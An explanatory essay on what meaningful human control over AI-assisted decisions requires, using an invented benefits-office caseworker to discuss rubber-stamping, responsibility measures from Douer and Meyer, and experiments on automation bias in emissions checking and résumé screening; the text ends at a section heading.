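# Approving, understanding and taking responsibility: what human control over AI-assisted decisions requires

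## What are approval, understanding and responsibility in an AI-assisted decision?

In an AI-assisted decision, an AI system makes a recommendation and a person formally has the final say. For example, a system may propose a diagnosis to a doctor, a sentence to a judge or a target to an officer. The person's role is called human oversight or human control, and institutions rely on it to keep people in charge of what machines do. Research on the subject draws on philosophy, law and experimental psychology. Much of it starts from the problem that a signature shows that someone approved the outcome, but not whether she understood it or can fairly be held responsible for it.

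In an invented case, a caseworker in a benefits office receives 100 recommendations from an AI system in an eight-hour day, 50 to stop a household's payments and 50 to continue them. That leaves her 4.8 minutes for each if she takes no break. She can do harm by agreeing with either kind of recommendation, because a wrong stop denies a household money it is entitled to and a wrong continuation pays public money to a household that isn't entitled to it.

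Her part in the decision could take three forms. In the first, she is allowed to refuse the recommendation, but she clicks "approve" without judging the case or considering whether to refuse. In the second, she reads the file and understands it, and may notice, for example, that the system has treated a single insurance payout as monthly income. But she isn't allowed to refuse a recommendation, so she clicks "approve" anyway. In the third, she understands the case, is allowed to refuse, and can answer to the household. When someone calls to ask why the money stopped, she can give reasons that she weighed herself.

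If this last caseworker happens to agree with the system every time on a given day, the office's records will show 100 approvals for each of the three, and perhaps only the time stamps will differ.

### The terms, and the two people they apply to

The caseworker is the reviewer, whom the office asks to approve or reject recommendations. Approval is her act of letting a recommendation take effect. It requires no particular state of mind, so an office can easily count approvals but can hardly count judgements. Approving without judging is rubber-stamping. The caseworker who is not allowed to refuse is not rubber-stamping, because she judges every case, but her judgement has no effect on the outcome.

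Understanding means grasping the case, the reasons for and against the recommendation, and the system's limits well enough to judge the recommendation. How well depends on the decision. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot may have only seconds, and learns everything about the target from sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre still count the pilot as in control, because the pilot combines those readings with knowledge of the weapon and the situation to judge whether the shot is lawful. They reject a demand by other campaigners for "full" awareness of the target area, because soldiers have lacked it since at least the catapult. By the same reasoning, we can't tell whether the caseworker understands a case from the 4.8 minutes or from the fact that the file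 comes from a computer. A routine continuation may take her one minute, while a household whose members disagree about who lives at the address could take her a morning.

Responsibility here means moral responsibility. A person has it for a decision when others can fairly demand her reasons, or praise or blame her for it. Causing an outcome is not enough for moral responsibility, and legal liability can exist without it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven observe in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that some liability in tort (the law of compensation for harm) requires only a fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. One form of moral responsibility, answerability, means owing others an account of one's reasons. The caseworker who clicks without judging arguably owes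 the household such an account, but she can say only that the system recommended the decision. Writers on the "responsibility gap" ask whether, in some cases of this kind, anyone can fairly be held responsible.

Human agency is a person's capacity to make decisions that are her own. Accounts of agency differ, and the choice between them affects which caseworker has more of it. The chapter *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes agency largely in terms of authority: people define a system's goals and, in crucial choices, keep the power to reject or alter its output. By that measure, the caseworker who clicks without judging but could refuse has more agency than the one who judges the case but may not refuse. The order reverses if agency is measured by whether a person uses her own judgement. Neither ranking is obviously wrong, which suggests that "agency" covers at least two things,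 authority and the use of one's own judgement. They usually occur together in human work, but someone approving AI output on a screen can have one without the other.

The household is the decision subject, the party whom the decision affects, and it approves nothing. Its understanding is also separate from the caseworker's. A well-written letter can explain a decision to a household even if no official ever thought about it, and a caseworker can understand a decision fully without ever explaining it to anyone. The household's power to object connects it to the caseworker. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012), an article mainly about war by the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro, describes due process as essentially a right to question the rules and their application in a given case, and to appeal to informed human understanding. A household that telephones the caseworker who clicks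 without judging reaches someone who does not know the case, while the caseworker who is not allowed to refuse knows the case but cannot help.

### In the loop and on the loop

Two phrases from engineering and military planning describe a person's role in an automated process. A human in the loop approves each decision before it takes effect. A human on the loop monitors a system that acts by itself and can intervene. Asaro explains that the phrase "human in the loop" comes from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. In military use, the loop is the decision cycle the US Air Force calls the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. When he wrote, US policy kept a human in the loop for the use of lethal force, and planners had begun to discuss having a person supervise one or more systems as they carried out many of those steps.

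Defensive weapons already worked in roughly that way. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with systems that protect ships, vehicles or bases against incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a person might react too slowly. People set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and watch it so they can switch it off, but they don't push a button for each target.

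The caseworker is in the loop. She would be on the loop if the system stopped and continued payments by itself while she monitored it and stepped in when something looked wrong. A household could then lose its payments because she had not intervened, without anyone approving the decision. Being in the loop is stricter in that every decision needs her approval, but it does not guarantee more judgement. The caseworker who clicks "approve" 100 times may do so without judging any of the cases, and so exercise less judgement than a monitor who spends an hour on each of eight doubtful ones.

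Asaro made the same point about decisions to kill. He argued that having a human in the decision process is necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs time to deliberate, training and information, and must be accountable and responsible. He imagined a poorly trained person who has to verify targets from a list streaming on a screen and press a button to authorise each attack. Under enough time pressure, or without the relevant information, such a person may be "no better than an automaton". He added that people tend to hold someone less responsible for decisions made in those conditions, though they still hold her accountable. An organisation can make a person accountable by deciding that she will face the consequences, but that doesn't settle whether she is responsible in the sense of deserving them.

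Asaro also noted that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions about eviction, healthcare and other social and economic rights. The benefits office makes decisions of this kind, but the analogy is limited because the office can restore a payment and pay the arrears, even if it cannot undo what happened to the household in the meantime.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase "meaningful human control" arose in the debate on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention. In March 2013 a British defence minister assured the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors as only a small technical step, and as entirely legal if the controlling system properly assessed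 the principles of the law of war.

Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British non-governmental organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons, set the promise against the doctrine in April of that year. Some human always sets some parameters of a mission, the organisation pointed out, and that alone is too little. It called instead for meaningful human control over individual attacks, with at least these requirements:

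- **Information:** the operator and those who plan the attack have adequate information about the target area, the reasons why anyone or anything has suggested a particular object as a target, the aims of the mission and the effects of the weapon.
- **Action:** a human operator starts the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability:** those who assess the information and carry out the attack are accountable for its outcomes.

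The list roughly matches understanding, approval and responsibility, with two differences. Information is not the same as understanding, because an organisation can supply it without the person making sense of it. The caseworker who clicks without judging may have an excellent file open on her screen. Accountability also differs from responsibility, since Asaro's remark shows that someone can be held accountable without being fairly responsible.

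A few months later, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, gave the example that made the phrase memorable. A person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. Horowitz and Scharre gave the case its best-known form, in which someone sits in a room with the instruction to press a button whenever a light bulb goes on, and each press fires a weapon. They wrote that a human has fired the weapon, but human control over it is "far from meaningful" because the person knows nothing about the context or the consequences. Article 36 (2016) based the whole requirement on two premises, one of which was that pressing a button on a computer's indication "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not human control in any substantive sense.

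The person in the room is like the caseworker who clicks without judging, except that he could not have known better and she perhaps could. He is unlike the caseworker who is not allowed to refuse, because she knows a good deal. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended their diagnosis to cases like hers. They wrote that someone in the loop may lack information or options, or may be able to influence only the parts of a process that matter least morally. Even someone whose intentional acts contribute substantially to the outcome may not have enough control, if she cannot respond appropriately in the circumstances or is in no position to understand what the system can really do. In their view, holding people responsible without the relevant kind of control would be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Their account sets two conditions, tracking and tracing, on the system and the people behind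 it, in place of the requirement that a person be in the loop.

UNIDIR's *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations' institute for disarmament research, noted that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" after "meaningful human control", so that one speaker might mean control over a weapon system, another over its critical functions, and a third over each attack. The same ambiguity exists in the benefits office. The caseworker has a say over single payments but probably not over the choice of the system, the data behind it or how many cases she handles in a day. A claim that "humans are in control" could refer to her control over payments or to somebody else's control over the rest.

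Governments have not yet settled the matter for weapons. In November 2026, the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, as Anews reported in *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still demands a ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026).

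### What a single notion of control leaves out

The phrase "meaningful human control" has moved into general writing on AI and taken on a fuller meaning. Liu and Xu define it as the combination of human understanding, human intervention and traceable responsibility. This is hard to fault as an ideal. The caseworker meets it if she understands the recommendation, may refuse it and can answer to the household for the decision.

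Under a unified notion of control, the other two caseworkers both lack meaningful control, although they need different remedies. The caseworker who clicks without judging may need fewer cases, more training or a reason to read the file. The caseworker who is not allowed to refuse already understands the recommendations, so better explanations would not help her. She needs the authority to reject them. An office that measures only "control" could spend its whole budget on explanations without giving her that authority.

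Traceability causes a second loss. Liu and Xu treat it as central to accountability and want systems to log the input data, the version of the algorithm and any human intervention. Without such logs nobody can reconstruct what happened. But in all three versions of the benefits office case, the log leads to the caseworker, and it is easy to assume that the person a log identifies is fairly responsible. One of the chapter's examples could lead readers to this mistake: if an autonomous vehicle crashes because the user failed to take control promptly, the user is liable. The example leaves out whether the user had time to notice the danger or any way of knowing that the system had reached its limits, although Liu and Xu insist elsewhere on both understanding and effective intervention.

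Bundling also hides a disagreement about how the parts depend on one another. Article 36 listed accountability as a requirement alongside information and action. For Horowitz and Scharre, accountability follows from responsibility, and operators are responsible because they make informed and conscious decisions, with enough information to judge whether the act is lawful. Read literally, Article 36's list would let the benefits office supply accountability by naming someone to take the consequences. On Horowitz and Scharre's view, naming someone is not enough unless that person can judge the case. But even an informed and conscious decision may not be enough, since the caseworker who is not allowed to refuse knows exactly what she is approving but cannot stop it.

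## How much does a person's approval contribute to the decision?

A reviewer in the loop who is free to refuse authorises each decision, while one on the loop has only a veto. The caseworker who clicks without judging still authorises every stop and every continuation, because she could refuse them. If she were not allowed to refuse, her approval would only record a decision the system had already made, even though the button on her screen would look the same.

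Authorisation and veto differ most clearly when the reviewer runs out of time. Suppose the caseworker goes home with 20 files unopened. If the office needs her authorisation, the 20 households wait, and some may go without money in the meantime. If she has only a veto, all 20 recommendations take effect without anyone having looked at them.

If a person reviews every file, it may make no difference whether she is in the loop or on it. Douer and Meyer (2018) made this point in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, using a schematic autonomous weapon. The weapon's operator has the last word in both arrangements, and she weighs the same information to reach the same choice. Douer and Meyer concluded that, if time is ignored, both arrangements can give her the same share in the outcome. Her formal power doesn't determine how large that share is.

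### From authority to contribution

One way to measure the share is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if she had chosen otherwise. An earlier model, which Douer and Meyer discuss, gives a person a score of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make her choice decisive. The caseworker who clicks without judging could have refused each time, so N is 0 and she gets the maximum score of 1 on every payment. This score is a fair measure of her authority, but it is high for someone who contributed only 100 clicks. Douer and Meyer set the model aside for a different reason. It scores one known past event, while a system designer needs an average over future cases.

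Their own measure depends on how well an observer could predict the reviewer's choices from the system's output. If the observer could see only the recommendations and still foretell every decision the office makes, the caseworker has added nothing of her own. To put a number on this, they use Shannon's entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

X is the caseworker's choice, p(x) is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over "stop" and "continue". Entropy is measured in bits. If she stops half of all payments and continues half, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. If she stops 98 in 100, the entropy is only 0.14 bits, because an observer who always guessed "stop" would rarely be wrong. If she stops them all, the entropy is 0.

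Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the observer also knows the system's output, Y:

H(X|Y) = −Σ p(y) Σ p(x|y) log₂ p(x|y)

The reviewer's share, which Douer and Meyer call her causal responsibility, is the part of the uncertainty about her choices that the system's output does not remove:

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

It runs from 0, when the output completely determines her choices, to 1, when her choices are independent of it.

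If the caseworker overrides one recommendation of each kind on the day with 50 recommendations to stop and 50 to continue, she still stops 50 payments and continues 50, so H(X) is 1 bit. When the system recommends a stop, she agrees 49 times out of 50, so the remaining uncertainty about her decision is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or 0.14 bits. The figure is the same when the system recommends continuing. Her share is therefore 0.14 / 1 = 0.14.

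Her share is 0 if she overrides no recommendations and 0.47 if she overrides five of each kind. The share rises much faster than the number of overrides because entropy gives a lot of weight to rare surprises. If she ignores the files and tosses a coin for each household, her share is 1, because knowing the recommendation doesn't help anyone predict her decision. But her share would be 0 if she reversed all 100 recommendations, since an observer could then predict her decisions as easily as if she had approved them all.

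*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) misprints the formula's numerator, H(X|Y), as H(X,Y) − H(X). The correct expression, given in the 2018 paper, is H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the joint entropy, the uncertainty about the choice and the output taken together. Both expressions give the same result in the examples above, because H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit there. They give different results if the caseworker overrides ten stops and no continuations. Her share is then 0.37, but the misprinted formula gives 0.40.

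The formula can describe what a reviewer did or predict what a perfectly rational reviewer would do. The prediction depends on how well the person and the machine can each tell the two kinds of case apart. Douer and Meyer express this as sensitivity, the distance between the averages of the two kinds in standard deviations. A person or machine with a sensitivity of 0 cannot tell them apart at all. When the machine is set up for the same goals as the reviewer's, the rational reviewer's share falls as the machine's sensitivity rises, and grows with her own. In an example Douer and Meyer calculated, her share drops below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and comes close to 0 once it is more than three times as sensitive.

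So a better system leaves a rational reviewer with less to add, even if her authority stays the same. The calculation also assumes that she and the system have different information about the case. A caseworker would have even less to add if she saw only what the system had extracted from the file, and more if she could telephone the household.

### Two experiments

To test whether people behave as the model predicts, Douer and Meyer had 60 students, most of them engineers, play factory quality inspectors. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle on a screen representing an item, and either accepted the item as intact or rejected it as defective. The rectangles for defective items were taller on average, but the heights of the two kinds overlapped. Douer and Meyer varied the overlap so that half of the students could tell the items apart only weakly, with a sensitivity of 1, and the other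 half could do so well, with a sensitivity of 2.3.

A red or green light showed how an automated aid had classified each item. Each student did 100 trials with a weak aid (sensitivity 1), which was right 69 per cent of the time, and 100 with a strong aid (sensitivity 2.3), which was right 87 per cent of the time. Two in five items were defective. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

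| Reviewer and aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Best possible joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reviewer, weak aid | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Weak reviewer, strong aid | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Strong reviewer, weak aid | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Strong reviewer, strong aid | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The weak reviewers with the strong aid contributed almost four times as much as they should have. On the caseworker's scale, that is roughly the difference between overriding fewer than two recommendations in 100 and overriding nearly ten. Their joint sensitivity with the aid was 2.0, compared with 2.3 for the aid alone, so they would have done better to rely only on the aid.

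A rational weak reviewer using the strong aid would have shifted her cut-off a long way, rejecting everything except very short rectangles after a red light and accepting everything except very tall ones after a green light. The students moved their cut-off in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. They could tell that the strong aid was better than the weak one, but Douer and Meyer concluded that they still overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's, and so gave too much weight to their own poorer judgement. Underusing the aid in this way is the opposite of automation bias, and it shows that a larger human share in decisions can make them worse.

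In the second experiment, thirty students, all weak judges, worked with two aids that had the same high sensitivity but different thresholds for raising the alarm. One aid weighed the two kinds of error as the students' scoring did. The other was set to avoid missing defects, so it showed a red light in 80 per cent of trials, and only about half of those items were defective. The model predicts that a rational reviewer should contribute 12 per cent with the first aid and 73 per cent with the second, because such frequent alarms give her little information and she has to rely on her own weak judgement. The measured shares were 43 and 85 per cent.

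Something similar could happen in the benefits office. Suppose its managers set the system to catch every wrong payment, but the caseworker is more worried about cutting off a household that is entitled to the money. She then has good reason to override the system often, even if it is better than she is at telling wrong payments from correct ones. But she shouldn't distrust all its results. When the oversensitive aid showed green, it was right 99 per cent of the time, and the students still relied on it far less than they should have.

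Across the six conditions of the two experiments, the average measured shares correlated almost perfectly with the model's predictions (0.98). The model predicted well when people would contribute more or less, but a correlation can be high even when the predicted levels are wrong. Where the model predicted 12 per cent, the students' measured shares were 46 and 43 per cent. The students also got better feedback than people get in most offices, because they learned after every trial whether they had been right, while a caseworker may never find out that she stopped a payment wrongly.

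### What the reviewers thought they had contributed

After working with each aid, the students answered three questions about how much they had relied on it and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer converted the answers into a rating, from 1 to 7, of the student's own contribution. In the first experiment, the weak reviewers' ratings averaged 4.3 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong one. The strong reviewers' ratings averaged 4.9 with the weak aid and 3.9 with the strong one. Across both experiments, the average ratings correlated closely with the measured shares (0.94), but the students seem to have based their ratings more on how good they thought the aid was than on what they had done themselves.

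The students also rated how far a person who uses the aid "remains responsible for the classification process". For the strong aid, the weak reviewers gave an average of 4.3, well above the 2.5 they gave their own contribution. Douer and Meyer put the two sets of answers on a common scale, found that they rose and fell together, and concluded that the students judged others much as they judged themselves. But the two questions differ, because someone can think without contradiction that a reviewer contributed little and is still responsible. The raw scores are consistent with that view.

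People who only watch may judge a person's contribution differently. In *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020), one student in each pair sorted the items while the other watched from behind. The observers noticed which aid was better but gave this too little weight when they judged how much the first student had contributed. A manager who reviews the caseworker's record could make the same mistake.

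### The coin-tosser and the expert

A caseworker who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score. She understands nothing about the households and her decisions are bad, but they count as entirely her own because nobody could have predicted them from the system's output. An expert who studies all 100 files, finds that the system is right each time and approves every recommendation scores 0. So do a caseworker who approves everything without judging it and one who isn't allowed to refuse. The measure can't distinguish these three because it uses only the recommendations and the choices, which are identical in all three cases.

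It also doesn't measure what is at stake. The caseworker would score 0.14 whether her two overrides saved a family from eviction and corrected a serious overpayment, or she had just hit the wrong button twice.

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) describes a case like the expert's in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator starts a cleaning cycle that pumps detergent into it. If the sensor is faulty and the tank is full, the milk is ruined. But false alerts are so rare that even when the operator believes there is milk left, the tank is empty 99.8 per cent of the time. Checking an empty tank costs 750 shekels in lost production, and cleaning a full one costs about 5,040. Even when the operator suspects a false alert, the expected cost is therefore about 748 shekels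 for checking and 11 for cleaning, so he should always obey the alert and his share is 0.

The researchers then described an accident to five employees. An operator had immediately obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The one control-room operator among them thought he was largely blameless, while the other four held him fully or almost fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but see them as a warning that firms may blame people who were right to trust a machine.

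However, the four had an argument for their view. The shift supervisor had filled that tank half an hour earlier, and three of them thought the operator should have consulted him. Since a full tank lasts about four hours, his answer would have been highly relevant. The operator's score of 0 doesn't refute this complaint about a single alert, because the score is an average over all alerts.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, accept that the average cannot be used to judge a single decision, and add two measures that can. One is the person's share in the information behind the decision. It compares three estimates of the probabilities: one from the system's information alone (S), one from the person's own information alone (P), and one that combines the two as a rational person would (C). The person's share is D(C,S) / [D(C,S)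 + D(C,P)], where D is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The further S is from C, the larger the person's share.

The other measure is how reasonable her action was, given everything she knew. It equals e^U(chosen) / e^U(best), where U is the expected value of an action. The best action scores 1, one nearly as good scores close to 1, and a clearly worse one scores close to 0.

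Their worked example can be retold for a benefits office. Suppose the system recommends stopping a payment, and its record implies a 72 per cent chance that the household isn't entitled to the money. The caseworker's findings in the file would, by themselves, put the chance at 1 per cent, and combining the two rationally gives 8 per cent. She overrides the system and continues the payment. Her share in the information is 79 per cent, and her decision scores 1 for reasonableness. Both figures stay the same even if the household later turns out not to have been entitled.

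These additions solve part of the coin-tosser problem, since a toss that goes clearly against the evidence now scores close to 0. But a toss that happens to land on the better option scores 1, and so does a click on a sound recommendation that the caseworker never read. The measure compares her action with the evidence available to her, and does not test whether she weighed any of it. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) instead divides blameworthiness between person and machine with a causal model that takes account of what each could know, which can differ from what the person understood.

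Douer and Meyer claim to measure only causal responsibility, which they distinguish from the duties of a role, legal liability and moral responsibility, so none of this means that they made a mistake in their own terms. They argue that causal responsibility is worth measuring because meaningful human control requires a person to have at least some of it for the outcome. If they are right, a score near 0 is a reason to doubt that the person controls anything, though a high score proves little. A designer can calculate the score before anyone uses the system and, if it is low, give the reviewer better information or other work she can do well.

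Douer and Meyer also want the measure to protect reviewers. An organisation that keeps a reviewer in the loop only to satisfy a rule may expose her to liability and self-reproach for outcomes she hardly influenced. They suggest showing the score to reviewers and their managers, so that both understand more accurately what the reviewer contributes. They don't claim that a higher score is always better, and their results for weak reviewers with the strong aid show why it isn't.

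The premise about control is harder to accept for the expert, who would have refused a bad recommendation if she had met one. It seems strange to say that she lost control because the system made no mistakes that day. Over a longer period, her overrides would raise her score a little above 0, but the better the system, the longer the office would need to tell her apart from the caseworker who never reads the files. A low score is therefore a good reason to investigate how a reviewer works, but weak evidence that she does nothing.

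## What do people do when they are asked to approve recommendations?

An office can test whether its reviewers judge the cases by planting mistakes among the recommendations. If the system wrongly recommends stopping a household's payments, only a caseworker who reads the file has a chance to notice. Experimenters similarly mix right and wrong recommendations and count how many of each kind people accept.

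### Automation bias and its causes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), studies of aviation and monitoring tasks found that it takes two forms: people overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or they act on wrong advice. The caseworker would make the first mistake if she continued a payment because the system hadn't flagged it, although a letter in the file said the household had moved abroad. She would make the second if she stopped a payment because the system had counted a single insurance payout as monthly income.

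Research on this question is older than today's AI systems, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 book, describes some of it. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues found that people in flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. By 2020 researchers had seen dermatologists become less accurate when an AI system showed them a wrong answer.

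One cause is that agreeing takes only a click, while disagreeing means reading the file, and perhaps also writing a justification and falling behind with other cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that disagreeing can also harm a reviewer's career if her managers measure how many cases she gets through. Lack of time has a similar effect because it strengthens what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to the first answer they see.

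Another cause is deference. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) borrows an explanation from research on how people check the categories someone else has assigned to survey answers. Checkers tend to trust a source they like or consider competent, and they expect its output to follow some logic. A caseworker who sees an odd recommendation may therefore assume that it is based on information she doesn't have, and because she will sometimes be right, the habit is hard to break.

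People can also rely on AI too little. They often avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even if it still outperforms people, and Douer and Meyer's weak reviewers gave their strong aid too little weight. So a high rate of agreement isn't enough to show automation bias. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measured the bias as the rate at which participants agreed with the AI. By that measure, a reviewer who agrees with 100 correct recommendations looks as biased as one who agrees with 100 wrong ones. Counting agreement with correct and wrong recommendations separately is more informative.

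### Which errors reviewers catch

Beck and colleagues counted them separately, with 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a figure for a particular year and category of emissions, "according to the AI", and the participant had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had in fact written the suggestions by hand, so they knew which were wrong and why. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

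How often people caught an error depended on what they needed to know to see it. They caught 82 per cent of spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that required them to apply the rules for what counts as a valid figure, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. They had the information but did not understand it. The same could easily happen in the benefits office, where a caseworker may notice at once that the system has copied the wrong income from a payslip, but miss that it has applied the wrong definition of income.

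Lack of understanding also made people reject good advice. One correct figure for BlackBerry looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to account for emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21 per cent of participants handled it correctly.

Overall, participants were right about two times in three. Approving all seven suggestions would have scored 43 per cent and rejecting them all 57 per cent, so the reviewers added something, though not much. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to the AI's influence rather than the difficulty of the tables. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than most offices would tolerate. A caseworker who meets one bad recommendation in 50 may find it harder to keep looking for errors.

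Beck and colleagues varied three features of the task at random:

- **The cost of disagreeing:** half of the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to click "incorrect".
- **First impressions:** the first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- **Pay:** half could win a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate tenth.

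Only the requirement to supply the correct figure made a reliable difference. The extra work made people less willing to disagree, so they rejected fewer suggestions. They let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions by mistake. Overall they were no worse at the task. Their accuracy was 68 per cent, against 66 for the others, and the difference disappeared after controlling for who the participants were and how long they took.

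If the benefits office required a written reason for every override, the caseworker would override less often. Some households would lose money because she let a bad recommendation pass, and others would keep theirs because she didn't replace a good recommendation with a bad decision. Which effect is larger depends on how often the system is wrong and how good her overrides are.

The participants' attitudes mattered more than the bonus or the first impressions. A week before the task, 1,230 of them had answered questions about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors. Sceptics rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but were more accurate overall. A habit of disagreeing helps when four in seven suggestions are wrong, as they were here, but it might do more harm than good with a system that is nearly always right.

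People spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on correct ones, and they spent as long on the answers they got wrong as on those they got right. Time had no simple correlation with accuracy, although people who took longer did somewhat better once the researchers allowed for differences between them. A manager who looked only at how long a reviewer spent on each case would learn little about which errors she had caught.

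### Biased recommendations and matched candidates

Unlike a wrong figure in a table, discrimination often isn't visible in a single decision, because a firm can have a decent reason for inviting each white candidate and still reject too many others. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people who screen job applications correct this kind of discrimination.

The study's 528 participants, recruited in the United States, read a job description and five résumés, and had four minutes to choose three candidates for the next stage. Two candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. The researchers had matched these four for quality. The fifth was plainly unqualified and was included to check attention and disguise the study's purpose. Each participant first chose without AI recommendations, then completed three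 more rounds in random order, with balanced, moderately biased or extremely biased recommendations. The moderate bias imitated the bias of real language models or reversed it. In the extreme version, the AI recommended both white candidates and neither of the other two, or the reverse.

Anyone who chose three of the four qualified candidates had to pick two from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often the AI favoured the white candidates and how often, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model, these people picked two white candidates.

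| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: reviewers | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Extreme bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
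| Extreme bias against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's bias was moderate, the reviewers' choices didn't differ significantly from its recommendations. When the bias was extreme, they resisted a little but still followed the AI in most cases. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said that people were willing to accept the AI's biases unless the bias was obvious. But even obvious bias seems to have changed few minds. Recommending both white candidates and neither of two equally good Black ones is about as obvious as bias can be in a single decision, yet participants followed such recommendations about nine times in ten for high-status jobs.

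It is less clear that each participant made a mistake. The four candidates were equally qualified, so following the AI didn't lead anyone to choose a worse one. Letting a recommendation break a tie between equal candidates may be reasonable for someone who has no reason to distrust it. The harm appears only when many people break ties in the same direction, which is hard to see for someone who reviews one application at a time, however carefully she reads. The caseworker has the same problem if the system leans against large families in doubtful cases. Each stop might look defensible, and only a comparison across hundreds of households would reveal the pattern.

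There is also some evidence that not everyone read carefully. Participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended, in 345 of 2,300 rounds. The researchers excluded those rounds, but that can't have removed every careless reviewer, because with extreme bias, someone who took the two recommended candidates and picked the third at random would have avoided the unqualified one two times in three.

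The researchers also looked for ways to weaken the effect. Participants who took a test of unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates were about 13 per cent more likely to select people who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, although none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. Previous experience of hiring made no detectable difference, but few of the participants were professional recruiters.

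### Do experts do better?

Studies with crowdworkers may exaggerate automation bias, because crowdworkers earn little for checking a suggestion carefully and nobody loses a job or a benefit if they get it wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) gives this suspicion some support. Of the studies it collected, nine found the bias and four didn't. Those four had all tested experts on tasks that fitted their own work. Three others also used experts and realistic tasks, and found much weaker evidence of the bias than the studies with crowdworkers. The survey's subtotals don't quite add up to nine, but one study more or less wouldn't change the pattern.

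The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies had no incentive to review recommendations properly. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus for accuracy and it made no difference, which is evidence against a simple version of that explanation. But the bonus was small, and only one participant in ten could win it. Expertise may matter more than motivation. The crowdworkers did worst on errors that required knowledge of the rules, and an expert in emissions accounting would have recognised the BlackBerry figure.

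Field evidence is harder to interpret because nobody has planted errors in the recommendations. Stevenson's 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, found that they adjusted their decisions to a risk assessment tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. So people don't always follow a formal recommendation, at least when they are experienced and have the authority to ignore it. We can't tell from the drift whether the judges' decisions improved, because they may have been correcting the tool's mistakes or returning to their own.

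### Twenty seconds for each target

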